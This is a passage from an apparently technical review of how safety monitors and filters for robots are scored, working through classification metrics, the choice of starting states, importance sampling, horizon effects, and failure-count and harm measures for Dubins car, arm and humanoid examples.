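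The monitors based on total uncertainty and on the density of state and action score almost the same, with balanced accuracies of 0.930 and 0.929 and F1 scores of 0.926 and 0.925. But the density monitor misses 12.3% of unsafe states, while the total uncertainty monitor misses 2.8%. Their scores are close because the density monitor raises fewer false alarms. In testing, 23.1% of the density monitor's runs ended in failure, compared with 6.2% for total uncertainty. F1 doesn't show this difference either, because about 47% of the test states are safe (calculated from the published precision, recall and false-safe rate), and F1 and balanced accuracy behave alike when safe and unsafe states are about equally common.

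The maximum-noise monitor is an even clearer example. Its balanced accuracy is almost ten points lower than that of the state-action density monitor, but its safety rate is slightly higher. The two monitors miss nearly the same share of dangers, and most of the maximum-noise monitor's extra errors are false alarms, which do not by themselves cause a crash.

The false-safe rate alone is not enough to rank filters. Network disagreement has the best safety rate in the table, although it misses more dangers than total uncertainty or the transition ensemble. Among those three, the safety rate rises as false alarms fall, possibly because the fallback policy steers by the same value function the monitor uses, so a function that is wrong about safe states may also steer badly. The safety rates depend on both the fallback policy and the monitor, and results from six methods on one simple car are not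 enough to separate their effects.

### Easy and hard states within a class

Baygin and colleagues state that balanced accuracy stays the same when the proportion of unsafe states in a test changes but the error rates within each class do not. Adding easy states changes those rates, so the score still depends on which states the test contains.

Suppose Nakamura and colleagues had tested twice as many safe states, with all the new ones far from the obstacle, and the image-based monitor had labelled the new ones correctly. Its false-alarm rate would halve to about 1.3% and its balanced accuracy would rise from 0.980 to 0.986, even though the monitor had not changed.

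Many of the unsafe states in the existing test are easy to classify. For any one heading, the obstacle covers 0.79 square metres of positions. The region in front of it, from which the car can no longer turn away, adds only 0.32 square metres, calculated from the turning circle. So in about 71% of unsafe states the car is already inside the obstacle, where a filter can't help. The states that matter are the other 29%, in which a crash is certain but has not yet happened.

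The published shares do not show where the misses occurred. If they all fell in that 29%, the false-safe rates over those states would be about 5% for the image-based monitor and 17% for the privileged one, and balanced accuracy would be 0.96 and 0.91 instead of 0.98 and 0.97. This is a worst case, but it is plausible because errors tend to cluster near the boundary of the unsafe set. It shows that a test on a uniform grid can make a monitor look better than it is at the moment of decision. Anyone with the grid solution can find out where the misses occurred by scoring collisions separately from unavoidable collisions.

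A test may contain no unsafe states, for example when a robot completes every recorded run safely. The false-safe rate is then zero divided by zero, and Chicco and colleagues show that no value can sensibly be substituted for it. Accuracy and F1 can still be computed, and a monitor that always outputs "safe" would score 1 on both.

### Curves over all thresholds

Every score so far describes a monitor at one threshold. Nakamura and colleagues' Dubins car figures use a threshold of zero because they depend on the sign of the value function, so they do not describe a filter with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.3, the values the team used for the robot arm.

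A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has a point for every threshold, with the false-safe rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Both rates are zero at the highest threshold, where the monitor labels nothing safe, and one at the lowest, where it labels everything safe. A guessing monitor's curve follows the diagonal between these two points, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply near the left edge. As Collot and colleagues point out, a point's height above the diagonal is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the point highest above the diagonal gives the threshold with the best balanced accuracy.

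Seo and colleagues report three points on a similar trade-off. Their filter treats a prediction as a failure when the disagreement among the networks exceeds a limit. They chose the limit from held-out data, then lowered and raised it by 0.3, computing a new value function each time. The points show the typical shape of an ROC curve but do not form a true one, because each has its own value function. The false-alarm rates are again calculated from recall.

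| Limit on disagreement | False-safe rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.148 | 0.909 |
| As calibrated | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.941 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 0.561 | 0.013 | 0.712 |

Raising the limit from its lowest value to the calibrated one removes more than half of the false alarms and adds 1.6 points to the false-safe rate. Raising it further cuts the false-alarm rate by another 5.6 points, but the monitor then misses more than half of all unsafe states. A paper that reported only one of these rows would not show how sharply detection of unsafe states drops above the calibrated limit.

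Authors often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it. Baygin and colleagues explain what this area means. For a safety monitor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen safe state gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates safe from unsafe states perfectly, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The area does not depend on the proportion of safe to unsafe states, but it has two weaknesses for measuring safety filters.

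The area under the ROC curve includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those at which the monitor misses half of all dangers. Two monitors can have the same area while only one performs well at low false-safe rates. Baygin and colleagues also cite the statistician Hand, who objected that the area weights the two types of error differently for different classifiers, although the weighting should depend on the application.

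The area also ignores the scale of the values. In one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, three sets of predicted probabilities have the same area, 0.825, although one is much too moderate and another much too extreme. If a value function doubled everywhere, the area would stay the same, but a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.4 would let through states that it used to reject. Seo and colleagues had this problem with a competing training method that deliberately lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. The zero level of its value function no longer marked the edge of the unsafe set, and they had to find a new threshold from held-out data before they could use the method.

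### Putting a price on each error

The direct way to deal with unequal errors is to state how unequal they are. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed danger cost c. The average cost per state is then

Cost = c × q × (false-safe rate) + (1 − q) × (false-alarm rate)

where q is again the share of unsafe states. For the two monitors of Nakamura and colleagues, the published shares give a cost per 1,000 states of 11c + 8 for the privileged monitor and 3c + 21 for the image-based one. With c = 1 the totals are 19 and 24, and the privileged monitor is better. With c = 10 they are 118 and 51. The two lines cross at c = 1.6, or somewhere between 1.3 and 2.0 once rounding is allowed for. Anyone who thinks a missed danger at least twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer the image-based monitor on this test.

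The same formula shows how much weight the other scores give a missed danger relative to a false alarm. Accuracy sets this weight, c, to 1. Balanced accuracy sets it to (1 − q)/q, the ratio of safe to unsafe states, which is about 3.5 at the Dubins car's mix. In a test with 1% unsafe states it would be 99, and in the 47%-safe test of Seo and colleagues it is 0.9, so a missed danger counts slightly less than a false alarm. The value of balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix, but the relative weight of individual errors does, and the person who designed the test probably never chose that weight.

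A cost-weighted score lets the analyst take q from the robot's expected use instead of from the test grid, which can change which monitor scores better. If only 1% of the states the robot meets are unsafe, and both monitors' error rates stay the same, the image-based monitor is better only when a missed danger is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. This might be true for a car but not for a robot that packs sweets.

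The choice of c is a judgement, and reasonable people may set it differently. Reporting the crossing point means they don't have to agree, because each reader can see which side of it their own value falls on. Some researchers instead build the asymmetry into training. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) describes an earlier neural solver, MPC-guided DeepReach, whose last training phase gives extra weight to errors that make unsafe states look safe.

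Another option is to set a limit on missed dangers and compare only the false alarms. Mootz and colleagues, for example, calibrate three filter designs to the same permitted miss rate and count the safe actions that each refuses. If the false-safe rate is limited to 5%, three of the six detection methods of Seo and colleagues remain: network disagreement, total uncertainty and the transition ensemble, with false-alarm rates of 6.9%, 11.2% and 15.4% respectively. Ranking these three by safety rate gives the same order. The density monitor, which tied with total uncertainty on balanced accuracy, exceeds the limit.

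## Safety rate and the choice of starting states

Seo and colleagues ran their six detection methods under the same rules, so those six safety rates can be compared. Rates from different papers are usually not comparable, because each team starts its runs in different states. Even within one paper, changing the starting states can reverse the ranking of two filters.

### An average over starting states

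Let Z(T, x) be the probability that a run starting in state x stays out of the failure set for T steps. With a fixed controller and a simulator without randomness, Z is either 1 or 0. Let μ be the initial-state distribution, the rule by which the tester draws starting states. The safety rate is

R_T(μ) = the mean of Z(T, x) over states x drawn from μ

A test estimates this mean from a limited number of runs. The controller affects the result through Z, but the tester chooses μ and T, which are both part of the measure. Increasing T cannot raise the rate, because a run that has failed stays failed, but changing μ can raise or lower it.

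Suppose a share h of the starts comes from a hard group and the rest from an easy group. Then

R = h × R_hard + (1 − h) × R_easy

If one filter has a higher safety rate than another in both groups of starting states, it has the higher overall rate at every h. If each filter has the higher rate in one group, their overall rates are equal at some value of h, and the ranking depends on whether the test's h is above or below that value.

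Papers do not always state μ. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) defines the safety rate as the share of 100 episodes that reach the maximum length without a violation, but gives no rule for choosing the starts. Its filter scored 100% on a Dubins car that had to avoid an obstacle of radius 1 m in a square 4 m across. The starts cannot have been uniform over the square, because the obstacle covers about 20% of it and about a fifth of the runs would have failed at step zero. The task policy scored 1.7% without the filter, so the starts did expose the car to danger. Two competing methods also reached 100%, so this test cannot rank the three on safety.

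### Two filters that change places

Seo and colleagues give the clearest example of a reversal. Their Dubins car had to avoid the usual round obstacle. They trained an ordinary latent filter and their uncertainty-aware filter on the 1,000 expert runs plus 50 random ones. They used the grid solution to find about 10,000 states from which the car could still avoid the obstacle, let each filter's fallback policy steer from these states, and counted the runs that stayed safe. They also reported results for a "curated subset" of 181 starts in which the car was safe but faced the obstacle.

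| Measure | Ordinary filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe rate of the monitor | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy of the monitor | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Safety rate, about 10,000 safe starts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Safety rate, 181 starts facing the obstacle | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The ordinary filter's safety rate is one point higher on the full set and 19 points lower on the subset. If the 181 starts are among the 10,000, as the word "subset" implies, we can convert the rates into approximate failure counts.

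| Starts | Number | Failures, ordinary filter | Failures, uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the obstacle | 181 | 67 | 33 |
| All others | 9,819 | 133 | 267 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 300 |

The 181 hard starts make up 1.8% of all starts but account for a third of the ordinary filter's failures and a ninth of the uncertainty-aware filter's. On the remaining starts, the ordinary filter fails 1.4% of the time and the uncertainty-aware filter 2.7%. The ordinary filter's lower overall failure rate is therefore due entirely to starts outside the hard subset.

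Setting the two averages equal gives the share of hard starts at which the ranking flips:

0.370h + 0.0135(1 − h) = 0.182h + 0.0272(1 − h)

The solution is h ≈ 0.07. The ordinary filter ranks first when fewer than about 7% of starts are hard, and the uncertainty-aware filter ranks first when more are. This threshold is rough because the published rates are rounded. A rate of 0.98 could mean 150 to 250 failures, and 0.97 could mean 250 to 350, so the ranking could change anywhere between about 2% and 11% hard starts.

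The fallback policy needs little skill to handle most of the 10,000 starts. The geometry of the obstacle and the turning circle implies that a car driving straight ahead would hit the obstacle from only about 13% of safe states. A car that never steered would therefore score about 0.87 on evenly spread safe starts. By the same calculation, about 1,300 of the 10,000 starts are on a collision course, so the 181 must be a narrower selection. The paper does not give the exact rule used to select them.

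In operation, the fallback policy usually takes over when the car is close to an obstacle and pointing at it. The share of hard starts it faces is therefore likely to be far above 7%, which favours the uncertainty-aware filter. The full set of 10,000 starts would be the better guide for a fallback policy that has to take over at arbitrary moments, such as when the task policy's software crashes.

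The monitor's scores agree with the ranking on the hard starts, but the two measure different things. The ordinary monitor's worst fault, labeling unsafe states as safe, cannot cause a failure in this test because the fallback policy steers throughout and no run begins in an unsafe state. The two results may still share a cause. Seo and colleagues report that the world model's predictions become too optimistic near the edge of the unsafe set. A value function trained on such predictions can rate driving at the obstacle as harmless, which causes errors in both the monitor's label and the fallback policy's choice of action.

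### What each choice of starts measures

When starting states are drawn uniformly from the whole state space, the safety rate measures how much of that space a controller can keep safe. The rate therefore depends on both the quality of the controller and the size of the unsafe set. In the Dubins car test of Nakamura and colleagues, 78% of states are safe, so a perfect fallback policy would score 0.78 on uniform starts. A reader who did not know this maximum would think the policy was poor.

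A paper's wording can leave it unclear whether a test includes unsafe starts. When Seo and colleagues compared their six detection methods, they drew "random initial states" across all three state variables. Only about 47% of the states in that test are safe, yet their best method scored 0.967, so the starts must have been drawn at random from the safe states only. The paper's main text also describes its evaluation this way.

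Restricting the starts to states that an exact solution calls safe raises the ceiling to 1. The rate then shows how often the fallback policy succeeds where success is possible. Nakamura and colleagues used this rule for the 250 runs of their two fallback policies, which stayed safe in 240 and 246 of them. (They describe the 250 starts as the "zero-sublevel set" of the exact value function, which by their own definition is the unsafe set. This is evidently a slip, because they also say that the exact controller can guarantee safety from all of them.)

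Such a rule can still inflate a filter's safety rate by including many easy starts. If the 250 starts are spread evenly over position and heading, the whole grid has about 320 points, or about seven values per variable, and neighbouring positions are about a third of a metre apart. Few starts would then lie just outside the unsafe set, where a slightly late turn leads to a crash.

Starts near the boundary of the unsafe set test whether the policy acts correctly when its action matters. They magnify differences that an even spread of starts hides, but they can also give a good filter a low score. A policy that turns a few centimetres too late may fail from most boundary starts and still be adequate for a car that rarely gets so close. Small errors in the grid solution also matter most near the boundary, because they can label a state safe when failure from it is unavoidable.

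On robot arms, testers usually vary the positions of objects instead. For the simulated block task, Nakamura and colleagues placed the blocks at 50 random positions within 5 cm of a central point in each direction. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 random starts for their own block task. Such a test measures how often the robot fails when the set-up varies within the chosen range. Five centimetres is a small range, and a good result does not show that the robot would do as well with blocks 20 cm away or at another angle. Nearly every run begins with the arm clear of the blocks and nothing tipping, so the danger arises later, from the actions of the task policy. The safety rate therefore depends less on the starting states than it does in a fallback test, and more on which task policy the tester chose.

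Another option is to start from states that a task policy visits. This comes closest to measuring how often the robot would fail in use, at least with that policy. A careful policy makes the filter look better because it rarely gets near danger, while a reckless one may bring the robot to the edge of danger at full speed. An active filter also changes which states the robot visits, and one that intervenes late starts its fallback policy from harder states than one that intervenes early. Two fallback policies tested inside their own filters therefore face different starting states. A tester can avoid this by recording one set of states and starting both policies from it.

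*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts simulated runs from a mixture of the controller's usual starting states and another set of states, and uses the average run length to decide whether its filter needs more training. A mixture can cover both ordinary use and rarer situations, but the average run length depends on the mixing proportion, just as the ranking of the two Dubins car filters depends on h.

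Finally, a tester can search for failures, for example by adjusting the starting state until the robot crashes. A search can prove that a failure exists and show what it looks like, but the share of failures among the cases it finds doesn't measure how often they would occur in use. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities from an accelerated search may be misleading.

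Choosing starting states by searching for one filter's failures also biases the comparison in favor of other filters. If the test used only the roughly 200 starts from which the ordinary Dubins car filter fails, that filter would score zero by construction, and almost any other would look better. A fairer test uses failures that occurred without either filter. Seo and colleagues did this on a real robot arm by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a tower of blocks. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with theirs. However, the positions of the blocks varied slightly between runs, so some of these sequences might not have toppled the tower again even without a filter.

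### Doomed starts and starts chosen by the filter

If a test includes unsafe starts, even the best controller will fail some of the runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a short proof of this. Take the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the robot forever without a failure. Suppose a policy could guarantee permanent safety from a state outside this set. Adding that state, and every state the policy could reach from it, would then produce a larger set with the same property. This contradicts the assumption that the original set was the largest.

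The proof concerns safety for all time, but a short test can end before an unavoidable crash happens. A Dubins car heading straight for the obstacle from 0.9 m is doomed but crashes only after eight or nine steps, so a five-step test would record the run as safe. Doomed starts can therefore lower or raise the safety rate, depending on the test horizon.

Runs from doomed starts still give some information about a controller, because braking or turning can delay a failure that nothing can prevent. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* defines a "maximum time to failure", the largest number of steps for which the robot can avoid failure from such a state. A tester who knows this maximum can compare it with how long a fallback policy avoids failure. It makes sense to report these runs separately, since their safety rate over a long horizon is zero for every controller.

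When no exact solution exists and the filter under test is used to decide which starting states are safe, the safety rate can favour an overly cautious filter. Suppose filter A classifies 75% of the state space as safe and keeps 99% of runs from those states safe. Filter B classifies only 10% as safe and keeps all of those runs safe. B has the higher safety rate, 100% against 99%, but its safe runs cover only 10% of the state space, while A's cover about 74%.

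Letting a filter choose its own starting states can also lower its score. In the central example, about 8% of the states that the ordinary monitor classifies as safe are unsafe, compared with 2% for the uncertainty-aware monitor (one minus the published precision). If each filter supplied its own starts, their safety rates over a long run could not exceed 0.92 and 0.98, however good their fallback policies were, because the rates would reflect the monitor's errors as well as the policy's.

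*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) argues that error rates and success rates do not allow a fair comparison of learned safe sets. It therefore adds the "learned volume", the share of the state space that a value function classifies as safe, and the "verified volume", the share on which a sampling test supports a violation rate of at most 1%. Filters A and B would have learned volumes of 75% and 10%. A simpler way to compare filters fairly is to fix one list of starting states before testing and use it for every filter. A starting state from which no filter can maintain safety then lowers all the scores equally and does not affect the ranking.

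### Recovering an average from hard starts

Uniform testing is wasteful when failures are rare. If a filter fails in one run out of 1,000, a test of 10,000 runs yields about ten failures and about 9,990 runs that reveal little. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that the relative error of the estimated failure probability grows as that probability falls. For N runs and failure probability P, this error is √[(1 − P)/(NP)], or about 32% in this example.

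Boundary-focused sampling places more of the runs where the outcome is uncertain. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated arm, varying eight conditions such as the object's friction and mass. The first 10,000 runs were spread evenly over these conditions. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins, found the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and sampled another 10,000 runs only from that region. The study measured task completion rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety rates.

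| Runs | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 10,000 | 3,332 | 33.3% |
| Near the boundary | 10,000 | 6,385 | 63.9% |
| Both together | 20,000 | 9,717 | 48.6% |

The controller was the same throughout, but its success rate was higher near the boundary because most of the other conditions were even harder. Boundary conditions are therefore not always the most difficult ones. The combined rate of 48.6% is not the success rate for either set of conditions. If Kim had run 90,000 boundary tests instead of 10,000, the combined rate would have been about 61%. He wanted the balanced mixture to train a model that predicts failure, and it is useful for that, but the combined rate has no clear meaning as an estimate of how often the controller succeeds.

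Finding the boundary is hard in systems with many variables. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute trajectories that barely avoid a violation and use states along them to train a safety filter for racing. The same technique could supply starting states for tests. But a filter trained on such states should be tested on new ones, or the test would partly measure how well it has memorised its training data.

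Importance weighting uses results from deliberately hard starts to estimate the average failure probability over ordinary ones. Let p(x) be the probability of start x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. If a start is ten times as likely in the test as it would normally be, a failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure.

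Suppose a tester runs the two Dubins car filters from 500 new hard starts like the 181 and 500 new starts like the others. Hard starts are 1.81% of the original set and 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.0181/0.5 = 0.036. The others each have a weight of 0.9819/0.5 = 1.96. The failure rates calculated earlier give the following expected result.

| Result | Ordinary filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
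|---|---|---|
| Failures in 500 hard starts | 185 | 91 |
| Failures in 500 other starts | 7 | 14 |
| Safety rate without weights | 0.808 | 0.895 |
| Safety rate with weights | 0.980 | 0.969 |

For the ordinary filter, the weighted failures are 185 × 0.036 + 7 × 1.96, or about 20 in 1,000. The weighted rates match the published 0.98 and 0.97, while the unweighted rates rank the filters in the opposite order. Both calculations are correct, but they measure safety over different mixes of starting states. If a tester reports the two groups separately, readers can apply their own weights.

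In this example the hard starts don't make the average more precise, because two thirds of the ordinary filter's failures come from the other group, which now has fewer runs. The standard deviation of the weighted estimate is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 runs drawn at random from the original set. Hard starts improve precision only if they account for most of the failures. Suppose hard starts make up 1% of ordinary use, a fifth of them fail, and no others do. A thousand ordinary runs would produce about two failures. A test with 900 hard starts and 100 others would produce about 180, and the estimate of the 0.2% failure rate would be roughly ten times as precise.

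That gain depends on nothing failing elsewhere. If 0.5% of the other starts also failed, the true failure rate would be 0.7%. But the 100 runs from those starts would show no failures about 60% of the time, and the tester would then report about 0.2%. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how importance sampling can miss the less likely failure regions when there are several separate ones. The estimate is correct on average only if the test can reach every start that could lead to failure, and even then a single test can be badly wrong.

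A common safeguard is defensive sampling, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses for rare errors of language models. The tester draws a fixed share λ of the starts from the ordinary distribution and the rest from the hard one. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so with λ = 0.2 no failure counts as more than five. Without this limit, one failure from a start that the tester was very unlikely to draw could dominate the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also bounds the weights, in a method that certifies whole sets of starting states. Its guarantee is tighter when the sampling concentrates on actual failures and looser when the permitted weights are larger.

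Correct weights do not make the starting-state distribution p realistic. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) notes that a finite pool of candidate states may not match real deployment conditions. In the Dubins car example, weighting recovers only a simple average over 10,000 grid states.

### How the length of the run enters

The other choice in the formula is the horizon T. Seo and colleagues do not state it for their Dubins car test. It probably matters little there, because a car that drives straight at the obstacle from anywhere in the square hits it within about a second. For a robot with noisy sensors or unpredictable surroundings, the result can depend heavily on the horizon. An infinite horizon does not solve this, because the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state unless the system can be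 made almost certainly safe (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *EigenSafe*).

They start from the fact that the chance of surviving T + 1 steps from x is the average chance of surviving T steps from the next state. Going from one horizon to the next therefore always involves the same averaging operation, with failure states counted as zero. In a system with finitely many states, this operation is multiplication by a matrix. After many multiplications the largest eigenvalue of the matrix dominates, and the probability of survival approaches

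Z(T, x) ≈ c × φ(x) × γ^T

Here c is a constant, φ(x) measures how safe the start x is relative to others, and γ is the largest eigenvalue, a number between 0 and 1. Averaging over the starts gives

R_T(μ) ≈ c × (mean of φ over μ) × γ^T

Over a long run, the safety rate shrinks by the factor γ at each step, and the starting states contribute only a constant factor. So γ describes the closed loop (the robot together with its controller and surroundings) independently of μ. It still depends on the task policy, which is part of that loop.

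Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of cells. At each step, an agent moves in the direction of its cell's arrow with probability 0.6. It moves to each of the other three neighbours with probability 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1. Entering a grey cell or leaving the map is a failure. They plot the safety probability over 20 steps from three starting cells. The curves differ at first, but on a logarithmic scale their slopes converge to the same value. The φ values range from 0.286 to 1, so in the long run an agent that starts in the worst cell is 29% as likely to have survived as one that starts in the best.

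Small differences in γ have large effects over time. At γ = 0.9, half of the surviving runs fail every 6.6 steps, and such a policy would reach an unsafe state within a few dozen steps, according to the paper. At γ = 0.999, half fail every 693 steps, or about every 35 seconds for a controller that acts 20 times a second. The next table compares two invented filters. Filter A has a starting factor of 1 and a γ of 0.999, while filter B has a starting factor of 0.95 and a γ of 0.9999.

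| Steps | Safety rate, filter A | Safety rate, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.860 |

Filter B overtakes filter A in safety rate at about 57 steps. B fails in more runs at the beginning, perhaps because it handles hard starting states badly, but it is much safer afterwards. With the same starting states, a 50-step test would therefore favour A and a 100-step test would favour B.

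The approximation needs several assumptions, which are listed in the version of *EigenSafe* (2025) with the full proofs. The set of non-failure states must be closed and bounded. The probability density of the next state must vary continuously with the current and next states. There must also be a fixed number of steps after which the system, from any starting state, has some chance of being in any region of the non-failure set. The paper describes these conditions as mild for real robots, because joints have limits and noise smooths the motion and keeps the robot from repeating one exact cycle. It acknowledges that with little noise the required number of steps may be large. The steady rate of decline might then begin only after a practical test has ended.

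The deterministic Dubins car doesn't meet these conditions. It has no noise, and a car that leaves the square may never come back. From some starts its fallback policy keeps it safe forever, and from others it crashes within a second or two, so no single γ describes both. Many manipulation tasks have a similar problem. Once an arm has put down the bag and stopped, it faces no further risk and cannot return to the earlier risky states. For these systems, the starting states remain an essential part of the result. The eigenvalue is better suited to continuous operation, such as a vehicle driving lap after lap.

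Even where the conditions hold, γ excludes the first moments of a run by design. A robot that always starts in a crowded corner may fail mostly in those moments, and then φ matters more than γ. To check whether a single γ is appropriate, a tester can measure the safety rate at several horizons from two sets of starting states and plot its logarithm against time. If the approximation holds, the two curves become straight and parallel. If they don't, the tester has to report the horizon and the starting states with every rate.

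## Failure counts, severity and exposure

A safety rate counts a run as failed whether the robot brushes an obstacle once or leans on it for a minute. Many papers therefore also report "violations" or "collisions", but these words can refer to four different quantities:

- failed runs, meaning runs with at least one failure;
- failure events, meaning separate occasions on which the robot enters the failure set;
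- failure steps, meaning time steps that the robot spends in the failure set;
- harm, a physical measure of how bad the failures were, such as force or depth of contact.

### Four counts of the same runs

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), which tests simulated robots that follow written directions, distinguishes collision steps from collision events. It defines a collision event as an unbroken series of collision steps, so a robot that pushes against a wall for 30 steps in a row has 30 collision steps but one collision event.

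Suppose a tester runs two filters ten times each. With filter A, the robot leans on an obstacle once in each of two runs, for 30 steps each time with a force of 5 newtons. With filter B, it bumps into obstacles six times in one run, for two steps each time with a force of 40 newtons.

| Count | Filter A | Filter B | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 2 | 1 | B |
| Failure events | 2 | 6 | A |
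| Failure steps | 60 | 12 | B |
| Highest force | 5 N | 40 N | A |

If the tester ended each run at its first failure, the first three counts would all be 2 for filter A and 1 for filter B. Filter B would then look better on all three, because the test would never record filter B's other five bumps.

Letting runs continue causes a different problem when a failure is permanent. In the block sequence described earlier, the red blocks fell at the last step, so the count is one failure step. Another 100 steps of recording would have raised the count to 101 with no further damage. For permanent failures, the number of failure steps depends mostly on how early the failure happened and how long the tester kept recording.

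Event counts need a rule for when one event ends and another begins. Two benchmarks with different rules could report different counts for the same run. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated streets, counts one type of overlap once and doesn't count it again until the agent has moved more than 4.5 m away. It also adds a time penalty for active contacts but not for passive ones.

### Collision steps in the SPARK benchmark

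SPARK is a set of simulated tasks for comparing safety filters on humanoid robots. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested six filters on one of these tasks, in which a robot moves its arms towards goals among fixed obstacles. These filters use hand-designed rules instead of learned value functions, but the same counts apply to both kinds. At each step, the researchers took the smallest distance d(t) between any part of the robot and any obstacle, and counted

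C = the number of steps t with d(t) < 0

If an arm and a leg touch obstacles in the same step, that counts as one collision step. Each filter ran with three random seeds for 5,000 steps per run. The sliding-mode filter had the fewest collision steps on average. The potential-field filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, had the most, although it brought the arm closest to its goal.

They then varied the number of obstacles for five filters. The table gives the collision steps.

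| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

The control barrier function has the fewest collision steps with 15 obstacles, and the sliding-mode filter has the fewest with 30. Three of the five filters have fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which is odd if the count measures how often the robot hits something. A few long contacts may make up most of the totals, since one contact of 160 steps would account for nearly all of the sliding-mode filter's 168. The differences could also be due to chance, since the table gives no measure of spread.

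Ghosh and colleagues sometimes call these figures numbers of collisions, but their formula counts steps. The potential-field filter's 646 could therefore come from one long contact or hundreds of short ones.

### The average number of failure states

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also counts steps. Its "violation count" is the average number of failure states per episode, over 50 episodes with the same starting states for every filter. The team built latent filters on several vision models that other researchers had trained on large image collections. For some filters, the team left the vision model unchanged ("frozen"), and for others they continued training it together with the filter ("fine-tuned").

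The table shows two of these filters and the task policy without a filter. The humanoid fails when its hand touches a bowl, the Dubins car when it hits one of two obstacles, and the third robot, a simulated car, when it touches a hazard on the way to its goal.

| Controller | Humanoid | Dubins car | Car among hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |
| Filter on DINO-CLS, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 |
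| Filter on R3M, frozen | 1.88 | 8.44 | 73.42 |

These averages can't be converted into safety rates. An average of 0.60 over 50 episodes means 30 failure states in total, which could all occur in one episode or be spread across 30 episodes, so the safety rate could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.98.

In the third task, the frozen R3M filter has more failure states than the task policy without a filter. This doesn't prove that it causes more collisions, because a filter that makes the car turn or slow down inside a hazard adds failure states even if the car enters no more hazards than before.

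The count also depends on how the robot crosses the failure set. The Dubins car from the earlier sections moves 5 cm per step, so driving through the middle of its obstacle gives about 20 failure states, while clipping the edge to a depth of 1 cm gives about four. Halving the time step would double both numbers. Multiplying the count by the time step gives the time spent in failure, which is easier to compare across tests.

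### Measuring harm

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that adding up failure steps treats a few severe failures as equal to many mild ones. They propose taking the length of the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. In the invented example, this average is 6 steps for filter A and 0.2 for filter B. The measure distinguishes prolonged failures from brief ones, but filter B would still score better even though its bumps are eight times as forceful.

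*CrossSafe* (2026), which trains latent safety filters for several robot bodies, measures force directly. It records the largest contact force in each frame and scores each episode by the median over the frames with contact. An episode without a collision scores zero, and the reported figure is the average over 50 episodes. An average of 5 N could mean that 10% of episodes had contacts of 50 N or that half had contacts of 10 N, so readers need the paper's collision rate to interpret it. The median can also obscure a hard impact. An episode with one frame at 200 N and ten at 5 N scores 5 N.

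The maximum harm in a run would capture that blow. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a filter to prevent failure where possible and otherwise to keep the worst moment as mild as it can. Its harm function is positive inside the failure set and larger for worse violations, and a run's peak harm is the function's highest value during that run.

Peak harm can distinguish between controllers on doomed starts, where every controller has a safety rate of zero. In the simplest test, a point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the origin. An exact solution shows that 350 of the 4,096 random starts are doomed. The table gives safety rates from the other starts and mean peak harm from the doomed ones, for the full method and two versions with a part removed.

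| Version | Safety rate, safe starts | Peak harm, doomed starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 0.1499 |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 97.5% | 0.1660 |
| No fallback-policy runs in the training data | 83.9% | 0.1505 |

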